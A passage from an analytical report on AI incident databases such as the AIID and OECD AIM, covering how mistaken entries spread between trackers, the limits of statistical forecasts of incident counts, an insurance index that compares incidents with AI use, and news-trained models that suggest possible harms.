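Responsibility is also harder to identify than the type of system. In *Whose Risks Count?*, two language models agreed closely on which organisation had provided the AI system (kappa of 0.86 to 0.92), but less closely on who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84). The databases' labels can also mislead readers. In one case, the AIID lists hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside Meta, which could suggest that they shared responsibility for running it.

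Some errors are only in the wording. For example, AIM's entry on the Bosnian election deepfakes presents an accusation as fact. An official can resolve this in a private inquiry with little harm to the accused. But a published ranking of the worst offenders based on the same entries would repeat the accusation as if it were confirmed, so a person should check every name before publication.

European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, with exceptions for journalism. Companies don't have this right, so they depend on defamation law or on the monitor's willingness to make changes. An accurate entry can also become misleading, because AIM writes its summary when it creates the entry. A person whom a court later clears could still appear as a suspect.

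Correcting the original entry may not be enough, because other projects, such as the MIT tracker and RiskNet, copy the data. If the AIID removes a wrongly accused company's name, the name may remain in copies downloaded earlier. A monitor can reduce this problem by giving each entry a permanent number and publishing a dated list of corrections, so other projects can update their copies.

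## Using incident data to forecast harm

Forecasters use incident data to try to predict how many entries a database will add, how much harm will actually occur, or what new kinds of harm will appear.

A forecast can accurately predict the number of new entries in an incident database and still be wrong about harm, because entries can increase when a larger share of the harm is reported, even if the harm itself does not. New kinds of harm are also hard to forecast because the database has no past entries on them to extrapolate from.

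### Forecasting the number of entries

Abraham and colleagues, who compared the AIID with California's collision records, also forecast the AIID's self-driving and deepfake incidents a year ahead. For self-driving incidents they used ARIMA, a standard family of models that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. The version they chose works roughly like this:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.046 × (latest count − old forecast)

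The latest month's count has very little influence on the forecast. The count for February 2025 was four incidents after correcting for late reports, but that would raise a forecast of 0.65 incidents only to 0.80. The model predicted 0.8 incidents for every month from March 2025 to February 2026, which is close to the long-term average.

The forecast's 95% range for monthly incidents ran from −0.9 to 2.5, although a month can't have a negative number of incidents. If incidents occur independently at an average of 0.8 a month, about 45% of months will have none and about 5% will have three or more. A flat forecast also can't predict the launch of a new robotaxi service or a suspension, the changes a regulator would most want to know about.

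For deepfakes, the researchers used three models, which gave very different answers:

| Model | Incidents a month | 95% range | What the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | A high plateau |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | Continued growth |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | A decline from the peak |

The three forecasts average 9.3, but this average means little because the highest and lowest ranges don't overlap. The paper reports the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts as 46.7% of the highest, but calculating it from the published forecasts gives 84%. Abraham and colleagues sensibly recommend planning for several scenarios.

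The paper doesn't report checking any of these forecasts against later data. Its deepfake data ran seven months later than its self-driving data, so the researchers could have checked part of the self-driving forecast at the time.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) makes a longer-range projection from AIM's counts for January 2018 to October 2024. Monthly incidents and hazards rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. The paper's three scenarios for 2030 are more than 2,500 a month, about 1,000 a month, and a decline. It links the scenarios to how strictly governments regulate AI, but extrapolating monthly counts can't show what effect regulation would have. A change of software can also make a forecast like this impossible to check.

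In autumn 2026, AIM's total was growing by roughly 670 to 880 entries a month, similar to the early-2024 peak. This isn't reliable support for the lower scenarios, because the OECD replaced AIM's software in November 2024, a month after the data ended, and nobody can tell how many entries the old software would have found.

Cybersecurity forecasts have similar problems. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to predict sightings of individual software flaws. A model related to ARIMA was unreliable, even with information about each flaw's severity, because sightings were rare and came in bursts. For short-term forecasts, they suggest assuming that activity fades at a steady rate after a burst.

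### The table of phase-change probabilities

Abraham and colleagues also give a table of the chances that a type of harm will move from one phase to another. In their example, a harm in the "rare occurrence" phase has a 65% chance of staying there, a 30% chance of entering "rapid expansion", and small chances of reaching later phases. If those chances stayed the same, the harm would have a 42% chance (0.65²) of remaining rare for two periods in a row.

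The paper calls these numbers a "hypothetical example" and contains no such table estimated from real incidents. The "rare occurrence" row could not be estimated from either case study, because the software assigned no month of self-driving or deepfake data to that phase.

The researchers fit a related model to the self-driving data. It assumed that six hidden states produced the monthly counts, but the counts took only five values, from zero to four. The states ended up matching individual counts, and the researchers acknowledge that the data were unsuitable for this model.

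### Forecasting questions that depend on a monitor

Some forecasting contests use incident counts to judge predictions. Good Judgment's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked the public to predict AIM's total for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology between February and May 2026. AIM had shown 59 entries for the same months of 2024 and 103 for 2025. An early crowd forecast gave a 72.5% chance of 105 to 134 entries and a 2% chance of 165 or more.

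The total had risen 75% between 2024 and 2025, and another rise of that size would have given about 180. But the OECD changed AIM's software between those two periods, so forecasters had to guess how much of the earlier rise came from the new software.

The software could also determine which answer is correct. If AIM would otherwise show 120 entries, a new model that flagged 12.5% more would raise the total to 135 and make the next range correct. A few duplicates or a change in how the model labels industries could have the same effect. Hazards also count toward the total, so a series of official warnings about medical AI could raise it without anyone being hurt.

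The answer to a forecasting question based on the AIID would depend on what its editors add and when. The number of incidents dated 2024 rose in early 2026, when Atherton searched the Balkan press and added old deepfake cases. A contributor who had bet on a high total could submit a batch of old cases before the deadline. The question would need to specify whether it counts incidents by the date they happened or the date editors added them, and set a date for reading the total.

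### An index for AI insurers

Insurers pay for losses, so they need forecasts of actual harm rather than of news coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared data and standards for insuring AI agents. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced an index comparing incidents with AI use from 2023 to 2025.

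The incident side combines AIID entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The usage side combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and business spending on AI models, which counts twice. Both sides start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26:

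3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues describe this as a directional finding based on only three years of data, and they list biases in each source:

| Source | Main biases |
|---|---|
| AIID | Public attention brings in more reports, but routine failures get less coverage over time |
| Company disclosures | Better detection finds more violations, and the figures include prevented harms |
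| Lawsuits | Filings depend partly on lawyers' interest, come mostly from the US and contain unproven claims |
| User numbers | They miss how heavily each person uses AI, and nearly all business use |
| Tokens | Reasoning models use many more for small improvements, while efficient models use fewer |
| Business spending | It leaves out companies' own models and isn't adjusted for falling prices |

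The authors suspect that the AIID's growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of extra attention, which would make the ratio fall too quickly. They also argue that counting prevented harms inflates the incident index, so the measured fall understates the real one. But the index shows only growth since 2023, so prevented harms affect it only if their share of the total changes. Doubling the number of incidents in every year, for example, would leave it unchanged.

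The measured fall in the ratio also depends on including the AIID or lawsuits, the two sources most affected by press and legal attention. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two sources, but it rose sharply in the version that left out both of these. Trout and colleagues attribute much of that rise to missing company data for 2023.

Some of the figures don't fit the stated method, a simple average. The incident index averages four sources to get 3.77, so removing one could raise it to at most 5.03, and only if that source were zero. Yet the index rises to 5.94 without the AIID. The calculation may treat missing years in some other way.

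The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller fall than the roughly 56% a year implied by the full index. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. The actual improvement could be larger if detection also got better.

### Does the falling ratio justify lower prices?

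Insurance prices depend on the cost of incidents as well as their number:

expected loss = amount of use × incidents per use × average cost per incident

Suppose a company's agents perform 1 million tasks a year, one in 10,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $1,000. The expected annual loss is $100,000, or 10 cents per task. If the agents later perform 19 million tasks a year and one in 50,000 causes a loss, the expected loss per task falls to 2 cents, but the annual total rises to $380,000. If the average loss also rises to $5,000, the expected loss per task returns to 10 cents and the annual total rises to $1.9 million.

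Trout and colleagues see signs that losses are getting larger. They compare Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022, with later lawsuits over deaths and with a solar company's claim that Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These cases show that large claims are possible, but they don't show how much the average claim has risen. Even if the average stayed the same, a greater chance of very large losses would force insurers to hold more capital, which would raise prices.

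The index therefore doesn't justify a general price cut, and Trout and colleagues don't use it to argue for cheaper cover. It is also mostly about consumers, while the insurance would mainly cover businesses. They recommend linking premiums to use and testing each customer's system, because past losses are a poor guide when the technology changes quickly. A company whose agent performs well in testing might deserve a discount even if AI losses overall are rising.

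### Anticipating new kinds of harm

A time series can't forecast incidents in a category that nobody has created yet. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now label most incidents "other". A rise in "other" might show that something new was happening, but it wouldn't identify the new kind of incident.

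In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) tried to train language models to suggest possible harms. They collected 91,930 English articles published between January 2020 and June 2023 by outlets in 30 countries. GPT-3.5 described the AI system in each article and separately summarised any negative impacts. This produced 37,689 pairs of descriptions and impact summaries from 17,590 articles.

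The researchers trained GPT-3 and the small open model Mistral-7B to write a negative impact of a system when given only its description. They set aside 514 randomly chosen pairs of descriptions and impacts for testing, and compared the trained models with GPT-4 and another version of Mistral, neither of which had this training. They rated the answers for qualities such as relevance and plausibility.

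| Result on 514 descriptions | GPT-4 | News-trained Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a negative impact | 514 | 467 |
| Very relevant to what the system does | 387 | 411 |
| Very plausible | 511 | 447 |

Mistral also covered some subjects that GPT-4 missed. Given a description of driverless cars, GPT-4 gave job losses among drivers as a possible harm, while the news-trained Mistral gave an increase in accidents. About 3% of Mistral's valid answers concerned the safety of autonomous systems, compared with none of GPT-4's.

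Allaham and colleagues didn't check whether the suggested harms happened later, so plausible answers don't show that the models can predict harm. The random split also put articles from the same period in the training and test sets, so the models could learn about harms that were already in the news. Training on articles from 2020 and 2021 and testing on harms first reported in 2022 would have been closer to a forecast, provided the original models hadn't already been trained on text about those harms.

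Models trained on news also miss harms that the news doesn't cover. The researchers found that alienation and loss of agency, which appear in the research literature, were missing from both their news data and the trained models' answers.

Later projects have collected more examples without solving this problem. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) extracted 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* extracted 36,793 from 12,385. Both collections are useful for studying what the press covers, but neither can show by itself whether a model would have predicted a harm.

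Another approach is to find past incidents involving systems similar to a planned product. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks these incidents using the product's technical features, how it will operate and how people will use it. It also describes an earlier tool, Farsight, which uses embeddings to find incident reports similar to a developer's prompt. Such tools can warn a developer about a harm that is new to the company, but only if it has already happened elsewhere and been recorded.

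### What a valid test would require

Forecasters would have to publish their predictions and fix the scoring rules before the outcome is known. Otherwise they could choose the model, threshold or time period that happened to work best. They should also compare their forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming next year's rate will equal this year's.

They would also have to freeze the counting method, including the news sources, the software, its instructions and the rules for merging entries. Companies often retire hosted models, so it would be safer to use an open model whose files the researchers can store. The public monitor could keep improving while the frozen version ran alongside it.

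The outcome being forecast must come from a record that doesn't depend on the news. For self-driving cars, it could be the number of injury crashes reported to NHTSA per million miles. One team would forecast this rate using only past crash reports and mileage, while another would also use data from the AIID and AIM. If the second team's forecasts were no better, the incident data would have added nothing useful.

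One year of good results wouldn't be enough to show that a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 separate events a 70% chance each. If that probability is right, about 28 should happen, but chance alone could easily produce 24, the number expected if the true probability were 60%. Reliably distinguishing 70% from 60% would take a few hundred forecasts.

Nuclear power shows that forecasts of rare harms can be useful even with little data. Trout and colleagues report that early insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000. A later study compared the insurers' estimate with the accidents that had happened by then and found it was roughly the right size.

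A test for new kinds of harm could work similarly. Before a product's release, a model would predict the ten most likely harms, and the researchers would lock the list. A year later, people who hadn't seen the list would identify actual harms from complaints, audits and injury records, then count how many the model had predicted. The limit of ten matters because a model that listed every conceivable harm would never miss one.
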